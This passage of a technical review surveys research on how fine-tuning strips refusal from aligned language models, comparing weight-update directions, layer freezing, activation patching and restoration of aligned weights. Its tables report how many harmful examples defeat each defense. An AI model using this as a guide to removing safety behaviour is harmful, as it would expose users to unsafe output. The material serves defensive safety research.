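| Dolly instructions (benign) | 52% | 7% |
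| Identity-shifting examples (attack) | 84% | 42% |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers (attack) | 63% | 9% |

The strengthened model learned its new tasks almost as well as the original. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 36.5%, compared with 37.1%, and its helpfulness score after training on Dolly was slightly higher.

We would expect this result if fine-tuning returned weights toward their pretrained values, because the weights would have further to go. But strengthening refusal would also help against sideways change and bypass, because any damaging change would have to overcome a stronger tendency to refuse. Perin and colleagues attribute the protection to a flatter region of weight space, where changes in any direction do less harm, and this explanation doesn't require fine-tuning to undo Δ_A.

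R_ft was also higher in the strengthened models after fine-tuning, by 0.247 for Alpaca. Some of this increase is automatic, because the method lengthens the part of the weight change that R_ft measures.

### Overlap with the alignment update

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning updates favor the directions alignment had used. They compared base and aligned versions of five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights, so their Δ_A starts from W_0. They fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples. They repeated the tests with base models they had themselves trained on safe answers.

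For the top k directions of Δ_A, with projection P_k = U_k U_kᵀ, Ponkshe and colleagues define the energy kept as

E_k = ‖P_k Δ_F‖² / ‖Δ_F‖²

E_k is the share of the fine-tuning update's squared length that lies in the top directions of the alignment update, Δ_A. If fine-tuning only reversed alignment, E_k would equal the alignment update's own share in those directions, R_align², which is 0.64 in the example above. E_k would also be well above the share in randomly chosen directions, because Δ_A is concentrated in its top directions.

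After both harmful and mathematical training, the energy kept rose linearly with the number of directions and was about the same in alignment directions as in random ones. So neither fine-tuning update can have been mostly a reversal of the alignment update. A smaller reversal could go unnoticed, though. If 1% of the squared length of Δ_F pointed straight back along Δ_A, and the two updates were equally long, the reversion fraction would be 0.1, but the extra percentage point of energy would be easy to miss in these curves.

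Ponkshe and colleagues also tested models made by adding to the aligned weights only the part of each update that lay in the chosen directions. Compared with random directions of the same energy, the alignment directions improved accuracy more after mathematical training and made answers more harmful after harmful training. The differences were sometimes small. With three quarters of the directions kept, Llama 3.2 1B scored 3.66 out of 5 for harmfulness, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random controls.

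In another test, they fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay in the alignment directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy. If the harmful examples had weakened refusal by reversing alignment along those directions, the removal should have restored safety with little loss of accuracy. Compared with removing random directions, removing the alignment directions reduced accuracy more sharply and harmfulness at a similar rate. Repeating the analysis layer by layer didn't reveal any layer where harmfulness fell without accuracy falling too.

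Changes along these directions seem to have large effects on behavior generally. This is compatible with the LoX result, since six directions can be enough to produce refusal and also matter for mathematics.

### Why overlap has no sign

A second measure compares the main directions of two updates. For each update, Ponkshe and colleagues take the smallest number of directions that hold a chosen share of its energy. If the columns of Q_1 and Q_2 are those directions, and there are k_1 and k_2 of them, then

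subspace overlap = ‖Q_1ᵀ Q_2‖² / min(k_1, k_2)

The result is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one subspace contains the other. For random subspaces of matrices with d rows, the expected value is max(k_1, k_2)/d.

For every pair of updates, the strongest directions overlapped more than random subspaces would, even though the energy test found no preference for alignment directions overall. In the aligned models, the harmful and mathematical updates overlapped most. In the models that Ponkshe and colleagues had trained on safe answers, the mathematical and safety updates did. The harmful and safety updates were never the pair that overlapped most.

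If harmful fine-tuning mainly undid safety training, the harmful and alignment updates should share more directions with each other than either shares with the update from training on mathematics. However, in the aligned models, the harmful and mathematics updates both came from short training runs that started at the same weights, while the alignment update came from the developer's much larger training program. Similar training procedures could therefore account for some of the overlap between the two fine-tuning updates.

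Greater overlap wouldn't have demonstrated reversion either, because overlap doesn't distinguish movement toward the base model from movement away from it. Ponkshe and colleagues used the negated update, −Δ_A, as their reference because it points back toward the base model, but it spans the same subspace as Δ_A. An update that undid half of alignment and one that extended it by half would both have an overlap of 1. Springer and colleagues' score for movement in sensitive directions has the same limitation.

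Low overlap can therefore be evidence that reversion isn't the main change, but high overlap can't confirm reversion, because the weights could be moving either toward W_0 or away from it. Researchers need a signed measure to tell which.

### The direction of harmful fine-tuning

*AsFT*, a 2025 paper on protecting safety during fine-tuning, comes closest to testing whether weights move back toward their pretrained values or away from them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues subtracted an unaligned model's weights from an aligned model's to get the alignment direction. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10 to 500 harmful examples and measured the cosine similarity between the weight updates and that direction. An update pointing straight back toward the unaligned weights would have a similarity of −1.

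The similarities averaged 0.00063 and changed little with the number of examples. Harmful updates were therefore almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction. Cosine similarity is related to the reversion fraction by

reversion fraction = −(cosine similarity) × ‖Δ_F‖ / ‖Δ_A‖

The fraction for the whole model would be about −0.0006 if Δ_F were as long as Δ_A, and only −0.006 if Δ_F were ten times as long.

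The small size of these numbers is more informative than their sign. Yang and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.0085 between the alignment direction and random directions, and all six values they list for random directions are positive. Random directions should give negative values about half the time, and in a model with 7 billion weights, a typical value would be about 0.00001 in size. The calculation may therefore have used absolute values or something other than an ordinary cosine over all the weights. These discrepancies also undermine their claim that harmful updates are closer to perpendicular to the alignment direction than chance would make them.

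Reversion in a very small set of weights could still barely change a figure for the whole model. If S held a thousandth of the squared length of both updates, and fine-tuning moved the weights in S straight back toward their base values, the overall similarity would fall by only 0.001. If S held 3% of each squared length, as a typical 3% of the weights would, the same movement would lower the similarity by 0.03, which should be visible unless movement elsewhere offset it.

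Yang and colleagues also report that moving the weights along the alignment direction largely preserves safety, while moving them a short way in the direction of harmful training destroys it. They call the region where the model stays safe a "narrow safety basin". Their general definition of a basin allows movement both ways, so the safe range may extend some distance back toward the unaligned model, though it must stop before reaching that model, which isn't safe.

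Their proposed defense penalizes the part of a fine-tuning update that is perpendicular to the alignment direction. They tested it on training data containing between 0% and 20% harmful examples. On average, 4% of answers were unsafe with the penalty and 22% with ordinary fine-tuning, while accuracy on the new task was about the same. This suggests that perpendicular movement caused much of the loss of safety. But if nearly all of an update is perpendicular, the penalty also keeps the model close to its aligned weights in general, so a penalty on all movement might have worked as well.

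The evidence suggests that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights mostly perpendicular to the alignment update. This rules out a large reversion of the whole model in the setting Yang and colleagues tested. It doesn't show whether sideways change or bypass caused the damage, because the measurement doesn't separate the safety-critical weights from the rest.

### The direction of benign fine-tuning

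Benign data might move the weights differently, since they don't directly train the model to comply with harmful requests. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 5,000 benign examples from Dolly and measured the weights' movement along three reference directions throughout training.

To get two "danger" directions, they trained the original Qwen model on two sets of harmful examples and subtracted its starting weights. To get a "safety" direction, they gave it additional safety training with DPO and did the same. Moving the model's weights along a danger direction made it less safe, and moving them along the safety direction made it safer. If V is one of these directions and Δ_t is the weight change after t steps of benign training, the movement along V is

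projection = (Δ_t · V) / ‖V‖

The projections on both danger directions rose steadily during training, while the projection on the safety direction stayed near zero. A safety score from a separate model fell from about 5 to below 1.

Most of the movement came before most of the damage. At first, the danger projections rose quickly from 0 to about 6, while the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The movement then slowed and the score collapsed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of a safe region of limited size. The early movement fits less well with Springer and colleagues' theory, which predicts a slow start. However, the danger directions may not be the ones to which refusal is most sensitive.

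The flat safety projection doesn't show that alignment stayed intact, or even that the weights didn't revert. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' "base model" is the aligned Qwen3-8B that they were about to fine-tune. Their safety direction leads from W_A to a model with extra safety training, and its opposite doesn't lead back to W_0. The extra training could have changed quite different weights from the original alignment, so a projection near zero on this direction is compatible with any reversion fraction.

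The danger directions have the same starting point, so they may or may not lead partly back toward the base model. They may also reflect something other than danger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues produced both of them with SFT, which they also used to train on Dolly, but used DPO for the safety direction. Two SFT updates could resemble each other because both teach a model to imitate written answers. This is a serious possibility because Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and mathematical updates overlap more with each other than either does with Δ_A. Measuring movement along a direction from a second benign dataset would help to distinguish this resemblance from movement toward danger.

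### Benign and harmful updates compared

*Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026) includes such a benign control. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary benign requests, and separately on reworded versions that the aligned model was more likely to refuse. Both sets used the same harmless answers. They also trained the model on two harmful datasets, Shadow Alignment and LLM-LAT. All runs began from the same aligned weights and the same LoRA starting values.

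Wang, Hu and colleagues compared the updates early in training, but only in the value matrices in attention, which determine what information passes between positions. They calculated cosine similarities for all the weights in these matrices, then for the 5% in each matrix where the updates from ordinary and reworded requests differed most.

| Updates compared | All value-matrix weights | Selected 5% |
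|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and reworded benign requests | 0.62 | −0.06 |
| Ordinary requests and Shadow Alignment | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Reworded requests and Shadow Alignment | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary requests and LLM-LAT | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Reworded requests and LLM-LAT | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Shadow Alignment and LLM-LAT | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Across all the weights, the updates from ordinary benign training were almost as similar to harmful updates as those from training on the reworded requests. But in longer runs with more examples, ordinary requests left the harmfulness score at 1.13 out of 5, while reworded requests raised it to 2.82 and LLM-LAT raised it to 4.64. Similarity to harmful updates therefore doesn't by itself explain the loss of refusal, which weakens the case that movement along a danger direction caused the damage in Qwen3-8B.

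The selected weights show a somewhat clearer difference, especially in similarity to LLM-LAT, which was 0.13 for reworded requests and 0.04 for ordinary ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues consider this consistent with a shared harmful component. The evidence is modest, because similarity to Shadow Alignment differed little, at 0.23 and 0.20. The drop from 0.62 to −0.06 between the two benign updates is also partly due to the selection, because the researchers chose the weights where those updates differed most.

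As in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' experiment, every update starts at W_A, and none of the comparisons includes W_0. Two updates can have a positive similarity whether they both move toward the base model, away from it, or in an unrelated direction. The results show that benign and harmful fine-tuning share part of their direction in this model, but not whether that shared direction is toward the base model.

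For benign data, the best evidence about reversion is therefore Ponkshe and colleagues' energy test, which does use W_0. Its results make it unlikely that mathematical training mainly reverses alignment, but the test doesn't cover general instruction data such as Dolly, which damaged refusal much more than mathematics did in Perin and colleagues' experiments.

### Signed movement on pruned weights

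No published study appears to report signed movement toward W_0 on safety-critical weights chosen by pruning, after fine-tuning on either harmful or benign data. Yang and colleagues compared harmful updates with the alignment direction, but over the whole model. Glass and colleagues calculated a reversal fraction for their own edit rather than for Δ_A. Bach and colleagues used gradients from single examples rather than a completed fine-tuning update, and they didn't choose the weights by pruning.

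*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a narrowly fine-tuned model's activations move toward the base model's in deeper layers. This doesn't show whether the weights also move back toward their pretrained values, because different weight changes could produce the same shift in activations.

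## Freezing tests with the safety-critical weights held fixed

Researchers can test whether safety-critical weights have to change for fine-tuning to stop a model from refusing, even without measuring whether those weights move toward their pretrained values. Freezing a set S of these weights during fine-tuning prevents them from reverting to those values or changing in any other direction. If the model stops refusing anyway, changes to S were not necessary for the loss of refusal.

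### What a freezing test can show

This doesn't mean that the weights in S stay the same when they aren't frozen. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two weights, s and r, is above 0. Alignment raised s from 0 to 2 and left r at 0, so s is the only safety-critical weight. Harmful fine-tuning then lowers the sum to −1. Both weights affect the sum equally, so training lowers each by 1.5. This leaves s at 0.5, a reversion fraction of 0.75.

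If we freeze s at 2 and repeat the training, r falls by 3, the sum is again −1, and the model again complies. The test correctly shows that the model could lose refusal without s reverting. But when s was not frozen, fine-tuning undid three quarters of the alignment update on s.

The conclusion also applies only to the frozen weights. If S leaves out some of the weights that refusal depends on, fine-tuning could still return those to their pretrained values.

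When the model keeps refusing, the result needs a control, because freezing any weights leaves fewer to train, which could by itself weaken the effect of fine-tuning. Researchers can check for this by freezing an equal number of weights elsewhere.

### Freezing individual weights

Wei and colleagues ran the first well-known test of this kind using Llama-2-7B-chat. They fine-tuned the model on 10, 50 or 100 benign examples from Alpaca while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) with their list of refusal phrases.

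| Training examples | ASR, nothing frozen | ASR, 9.61% frozen | ASR, 19.22% frozen | ASR, 28.83% frozen | ASR, 48.05% frozen | ASR, 67.27% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

With 100 examples, freezing up to 48% of the weights made no difference to the ASR, and freezing 67% lowered it by only five points. Freezing helped more with 10 examples, lowering the ASR from 0.53 to 0.23.

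Wei and colleagues froze much larger sets of weights than the one they had found by pruning, which was under 3% of the weights. They chose the frozen sets by safety score alone, without removing the weights that ordinary answers need. But the smallest frozen set probably contained nearly all of the pruned one. The best pruning results came from taking roughly the top 5% of weights for safety and discarding some of them, so the remaining weights should all be within the frozen top 10%. If so, the weights whose deletion destroys refusal could not change in any of the frozen runs, and fine-tuning on 100 benign examples still removed refusal almost completely.

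Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning bypasses the original safety mechanism by creating new pathways, but they didn't examine the fine-tuned models' internal states to confirm this. Li, Su and colleagues raise the related possibility that other neurons take over the function of a frozen region.

Freezing scattered weights is also a weak restriction. Each output of a matrix is a sum over one row of weights, each multiplied by an input. If 70% of a row of 4,096 weights is frozen, about 1,200 can still change, which is enough to make the row's output differ from what it was in the aligned model. When a whole layer is frozen, it still gives the same output as before for the same input.

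The improvement with 10 examples is hard to interpret because Wei and colleagues report no control in which they froze the same number of other weights. Training only a third of the model on 10 examples might do less damage whichever third is trained.

### Studies in which freezing preserved refusal

Other researchers report that freezing works. Li, Yao and colleagues proposed safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), which freezes their safety layers and trains the rest. According to Baek's slides, SPPFT produced a much lower rate of harmful answers than full fine-tuning, with similar performance on the new task. Zhao and colleagues also found that freezing their safety neurons preserved refusal. Li, Su and colleagues point out that this finding conflicts with Wei and colleagues' result.

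Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, offer a reason to expect freezing to work. They propose that safety alignment mostly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and gives it some standard ways to refuse. A small number of components could be enough for that. They sort a model's units, roughly its neurons, into four types: those that matter only for safety, those that matter only for utility, complex units that matter for both, and redundant units that matter for neither. When they froze about 7.5% of the model, chosen for its importance to safety, the models learned from Alpaca and Dolly and kept their safety.

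Even where freezing works, it can't distinguish reversion from sideways change, because it prevents both.

The difference between benign and harmful data may explain some of the disagreement. Benign examples don't reward the model for answering harmful requests, so any loss of refusal is a side effect. If that side effect comes mainly from changes to certain neurons, freezing them can prevent it, because the training loss doesn't specifically push the other weights to produce it instead. With harmful examples, the loss stays high while the model refuses, so the gradient keeps pushing every free weight toward compliance, and freezing should work less well. Wei and colleagues' result with Alpaca doesn't fit this explanation, although 100 examples raised the ASR to 0.94 in their setting, which is unusually severe damage for benign data.

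### Finding the layers to freeze

The most thorough freezing experiments come from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned six aligned models on 5 to 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Tulu-3-8B-DPO (built on the same pretrained model), the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B.

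They first used activation patching to look for where in the network the damage occurs. They ran the aligned and fine-tuned models on the same text and, at one layer, replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state with the aligned model's for the prompt and every token of the answer. The layers above the patch kept their fine-tuned weights.

A patch at layer 15 replaces the fine-tuned model's hidden state with the aligned model's. If the fine-tuned model then refuses, its upper layers can still turn a normal hidden state into a refusal, so the damage that matters must have entered the hidden state at layer 15 or below. If it still complies, the layers above the patch are enough to prevent refusal even when they receive the aligned model's state.

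Refusal returned abruptly as the patched layer got deeper. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the shallowest measured layer at which patching restores at least half of the refusal rate obtained by patching the last layer. With 100 harmful examples, this depth was between 47% and 81% of the way through the network, depending on the model. It was the same on average with 50 examples, but shallower with the smallest number that removed refusal.

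A natural defense is to freeze every layer up to the transition. In Llama-3.1-8B, the transition averaged layer 17 in the first set of runs, so Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17, or 18 of the model's 32 layers. In the separate runs they later compared with the frozen ones, the transition was at layer 15 for all three seeds, so the freeze covered it there too. As a control, they froze the last 18 layers instead.

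### Freezing up to the transition depth

Freezing the safety-critical weights preserved almost no refusal in any of the six models when they were fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. The ranges below cover the three seeds. "Refusal" is the share of 100 AdvBench prompts to which the model gave a fluent answer containing a refusal phrase, and "unsafe" is the share of answers that Llama Guard, a model trained to classify harmful text, labeled unsafe.

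| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal, aligned | Refusal, frozen run | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe, frozen run | Unsafe, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.74 | 0.89–0.92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.49–0.72 | 0.84–0.88 |
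| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.23–0.63 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.77–0.89 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.92–0.97 |

These runs used LoRA on the attention matrices alone, so in the Llama model every MLP and the attention matrices in the first 18 layers kept their aligned values. The matrices that could change hold about 7% of the model's weights, so Lee and colleagues held far more of the model fixed than Wei and colleagues did. Refusal still disappeared, both in these runs and when they used full fine-tuning on the 14 upper layers instead of LoRA.

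This is good evidence that reversion in the first 18 layers isn't necessary for the loss of refusal. If the safety layers are in about the same place in Llama-3.1-8B as in Llama-3-8B, the frozen part contained all of them.

Alignment probably changed the upper layers too, so the bypass could include some reversion there. Experiments on other models make it unlikely that reversion explains most of the loss of refusal, at least in the runs that changed only attention. Zhou and colleagues' model stayed nearly as safe when all its attention weights were returned to their earlier values, and Zong and colleagues' RealSafe model still refused 61 of 100 harmful prompts after the same change. If Llama-3.1-8B behaves like either of them, returning the attention weights in 14 layers to their base values would leave much of its refusal in place, whereas fine-tuning those same weights left at most 1%.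 Returning them to their base values in Llama-3.1-8B would be a simple way to check, but nobody appears to have tried it.

Lee and colleagues also tested SPPFT on the four models for which Li, Yao and colleagues had published safety layers. They used full fine-tuning, as SPPFT does, with 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Safety layers frozen | Refusal, aligned | Refusal, no freeze | Refusal, SPPFT | Refusal, control |
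|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.01–0.13 | 0.00–0.10 | 0.05–0.14 |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.12–0.19 | 0.04–0.15 |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.00–0.03 |

Freezing the published layers preserved little refusal in any model, and no more than freezing an equally wide band of layers higher in the network did. In Llama 2, freezing the higher band preserved slightly more.

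It is unclear how far this contradicts the original results. Lee and colleagues say that Li, Yao and colleagues tested SPPFT only on ordinary instruction data and on backdoor data, which trains a model to misbehave when its input contains a trigger, but Baek's slides also list a test on harmful data. In both accounts, SPPFT did well in the original tests, so the number or mix of harmful examples may have differed.

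### How the damage moved to later layers

Lee and colleagues then repeated the patching experiment on the frozen Llama models, to find out where the damage had gone.

| Layers frozen | Transition depth for each seed |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

Part of this shift is unavoidable because frozen layers compute the same hidden states in both models, so patching there changes nothing and the transition has to be above them. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the transition had to be at layer 18 or higher, but it was at layer 27 or 28, and patches at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost no refusal. Freezing layers 0 to 5 did not move the transition.

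Lee and colleagues also patched in the opposite direction, with consistent results. They copied hidden states from the frozen-run model into the aligned Llama model, one layer at a time. At layers 28, 30 and 31, this lowered refusal from at least 0.93 to 0. States from a model fine-tuned on benign data left refusal at 0.70 or higher at the same layers, so mixing two models doesn't by itself explain the drop.

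In the ordinary run, fine-tuning also changed layers 18 to 31, but those changes didn't stop refusal when the layers received a normal hidden state from layer 15. In the frozen run, the same layers always received a normal state for the prompt, and the changes to them did stop refusal. Freezing the lower layers had therefore caused fine-tuning to change the upper layers differently.

The update sizes show a similar adjustment. As Lee and colleagues froze more of the network, the total update shrank to 0.55 times its size in the ordinary run, but the average update per unfrozen matrix grew to 1.57 times its ordinary size. In the earlier two-weight example, r likewise moves twice as far once s is frozen.

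The Llama experiment also shows the main limit of freezing tests. Fine-tuning could remove refusal with the first 18 layers frozen, but when those layers were free to change, the important damage occurred there. Patching can't show whether the weights in those layers moved back toward their base values.

The other five models give weaker evidence of relocation. Their transitions were two to nine layers above the frozen part, and most had been close to its edge before the freeze. A shift of two layers is not much more than the freeze requires. Lee and colleagues also measured most depths only every three to five layers, and they ran the full series of freezes only on Llama.

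### When freezing holds

With fewer harmful examples, freezing the same layers could preserve nearly all refusal. Lee and colleagues tested each model with a small number of examples that still removed refusal when nothing was frozen. Neither 5 nor 10 examples removed refusal in OLMo-2-13B, so they could not test freezing on that model.

| Model | Harmful examples | Refusal, no freeze | Refusal, frozen run | Refusal, control |
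|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.16–0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 0.10–0.18 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.30–0.50 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.21–0.52 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.33–0.60 | 0.26–0.35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 0.05–0.13 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.80–0.87 |

The control did much worse than the freeze in Llama and OLMo-2-7B, so the protection there didn't come just from having fewer layers to train. In Yi, the control worked almost as well as the freeze, so we can learn little about location from that result. In Llama, the freeze still protected the model with 10 examples but not with 25.

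Fine-tuning Llama on five examples thus removed refusal only when the first 18 layers could change, while 100 examples removed it even without changes to those layers. Removing refusal through the upper layers alone probably takes more training. That would fit the larger update to each matrix in those layers, as well as Wei and colleagues' finding that freezing helped with 10 examples but hardly at all with 50.

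The control doesn't fully establish that the lower layers matter specifically for refusal. A change in an early layer passes through every layer after it, so a small early change may affect all kinds of behavior more than an equally small late one. Comparing the loss of refusal with the loss of an unrelated ability would help separate the two explanations.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Llama on 100 examples that mixed harmful data with a legitimate task. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the model with frozen safety-critical weights kept a refusal rate of 0.74 to 0.92, compared with 0.00 to 0.10 without the freeze, and it still learned the task. At 15% harmful, its refusal rate fell to between 0.08 and 0.14. Freezing could therefore protect a company from a few harmful examples included in its training data by accident, but not from someone who can choose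 how many to include.

The measured effect of freezing also depends on the scorer. In the runs with 100 harmful examples, freezing lowered the unsafe rate in all six models even though refusal stayed near zero. In OLMo-2-13B, for example, the unsafe rate fell from about 0.9 to between 0.23 and 0.63. Across the six models, the share of answers that Llama Guard rated safe despite containing no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. When asked for a program to steal company data, the Llama model with its safety-critical weights frozen repeated the request and added that this "is highly illegal and unethical".

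Such an answer gives the user no help, but a phrase list counts it as a successful attack. Wei and colleagues scored their freezing experiment with a phrase list, so they may have missed a similar partial benefit. A study that measures harmful content could find that freezing helped even when a study that counts refusals finds complete failure. SPPFT still showed little benefit in the Llama 3 model, where the unsafe rate was 0.90 to 0.99 with the published layers frozen and 0.92 to 0.99 without freezing.

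In some models, fine-tuning also had less room to work around the frozen weights. Lee and colleagues froze everything except the last one or two layers and trained on 100 harmful examples. Refusal rates fell to between 0.00 and 0.13 in Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi. OLMo-2-7B's refusal rate was 0.33 to 0.50 with two trainable layers and 0.66 to 0.73 with one. OLMo-2-13B's was 0.71 to 0.78 with two and 0.90 to 0.96 with one, and it gave no unsafe answers with one trainable layer. Qwen's refusal phrases mostly disappeared, but at most 3% of its answers were unsafe, so training the last layers seems to have changed how it declined more than whether it did.

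Freezing the upper layers instead doesn't prevent the loss of safety. When only the first four layers could change, refusal fell to 0.32 or lower in all six models, and at least half of the answers were unsafe. SPPFT leaves these four layers trainable because the published safety layers begin at layer 6 or 11. *Surgery* (2026) describes another method, based on scoring neurons, that places the most safety-critical layers at 0 to 12, a range that would include the first four.

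### Keeping all the weights near their aligned values

A developer can also limit how far every weight moves instead of freezing a chosen part. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tested this with benign data. They first adjusted ordinary training choices, such as the learning rate and batch size, to make training more stable. For Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on Dolly, this lowered the ASR from 16% to about 5%, while scores for following instructions stayed similar.

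They then added an exponential moving average. At each step t, the method updates a second copy of the weights:

averaged weights at t = η × (averaged weights at t − 1) + (1 − η) × (trained weights at t)

The average starts at the aligned weights, which Kim and colleagues call "pre-trained", and follows the trained weights with a delay. With η = 0.99, the aligned weights still make up about 37% of the average after 100 steps, but less than 1% after 500. The method therefore smooths training more than it keeps the model close to its starting weights in the long run. It lowered the ASR to about 3% without additional safety data.

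The result suggests that much of the damage from benign fine-tuning is avoidable. The dataset matters too, since fine-tuning on samples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, produced an ASR below 0.2% even without averaging. Kim and colleagues used only benign data, so their results don't show whether averaging would also protect a model fine-tuned on harmful examples.

Averaging provides weaker evidence about reversion than freezing does. If averaging halves the whole fine-tuning update, it also halves the reversion fraction, any sideways change and the changes outside S, so refusal would improve no matter which of them had caused the damage.

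Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, block the harmful training signal itself. They insert a fixed layer after the model's last transformer layer. If h is the hidden state as a row of numbers and M is a fixed symmetric matrix, the layer computes

output = (h M hᵀ) h

The researchers choose M so that hM is close to zero for a set of harmful examples. Every term in the layer's gradient contains hM, so almost no gradient from these examples reaches the layers below. In practice, a threshold on the size of hM determines which examples the layer blocks. A second added module reverses the layer's effect on the hidden state, so the model's answers stay nearly the same.

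Across six combinations of model and dataset, the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning stayed close to its original level. The trade-off between safety and usefulness was clearer on BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. The method assumes that users can't remove, replace or separately retrain the added layer, so a developer would have to prevent this by some other means.

The fixed part here is new, and all of the model's original safety-critical weights remain trainable. The model still refuses because harmful examples barely change any of its original layers. The experiment confirms that the damage depends on those examples changing the original weights, but it doesn't show which weights they would have changed or in which direction.

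## Restoration tests with aligned weights put back

Restoration tests start with a fine-tuned model that has stopped refusing. Researchers return some of its weights to their aligned values and check whether refusal comes back. They usually don't train the model afterward, so the other weights can't compensate as they did in Lee and colleagues' frozen models.

If restoring the aligned values of some weights makes the model refuse again, then the changes to those weights were necessary for it to stop refusing, whether or not they moved the weights toward their pretrained values. In the earlier two-weight example, harmful fine-tuning lowered s from 2 to 0.5 and r from 0 to −1.5, and the model stopped refusing because their sum fell below 0. Resetting either s to 2 or r to 0 raises the sum to 0.5 and restores refusal. But only the change to s was a reversion, because alignment had never changed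 r.

A failed restoration is ambiguous too. If training had lowered each weight by 2.5, resetting only one would leave the sum at −0.5, and the model would still comply even though both changes contributed to its compliance.

### Resetting individual weights

In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues tried to restore refusal in 125 fine-tuned models by resetting as few weights as possible. They had fine-tuned five chat models on five tasks, such as writing database queries and summarizing dialogues. Each task came in five versions, with between 0 and 1,500 harmful examples mixed in.

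To choose the weights, they run 256 harmful prompts through the aligned model and average its hidden states at the last token, two-thirds of the way through the network. They do the same with the fine-tuned model and compare the two averages by cosine similarity. The method then has four steps:

1. Compute a gradient for every weight up to that layer, which shows how the weight would have to move to make the two averages more similar.
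2. Keep only the weights for which this movement leads toward the aligned value. In symbols, gradient × (W_F − W_A) must be positive when the loss is the negative similarity.
3. Of these, take the 0.2% with the largest gradients and copy their values from the aligned model.
4. Repeat with fresh gradients, for up to 20 rounds.

Suppose a weight has a base value of 0.10 and an aligned value of 0.16. Fine-tuning could lower it to 0.13, which is partial reversion, or raise it to 0.25, which moves it further from the base value. The method can reset it to 0.16 in either case if the gradient favors moving it in that direction. The calculation does not use the base value, so it does not distinguish reversion from the opposite change.

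Resetting weights can also erase what the model learned about its new task, so the researchers check task performance after five rounds. If it has fallen by 5% or more, they start again and add a rollback to every round. The rollback compares average hidden states on 256 ordinary prompts from the task data, then returns 20% of the newly reset weights to their fine-tuned values, choosing those that matter most for that average. Only 9 of the 125 models needed the rollback.

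Across all 125 models, the average harmful rate fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, while task performance dropped by 2.93%. The harmful rate is the share of 700 harmful questions for which a judge model rated the answer harmful. The models trained with 1,500 harmful examples were the hardest test. The ranges below cover the five tasks.

| Model | Harmful rate, aligned | Harmful rate, fine-tuned | Harmful rate, restored |
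|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 4.6% | 60.7–64.0% | 1.1–4.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 40.6–62.0% | 0.1–4.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 56.4–61.9% | 0.4–6.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.7% | 52.9–56.4% | 2.0–14.6% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 2.4% | 51.3–54.1% | 0.3–2.1% |

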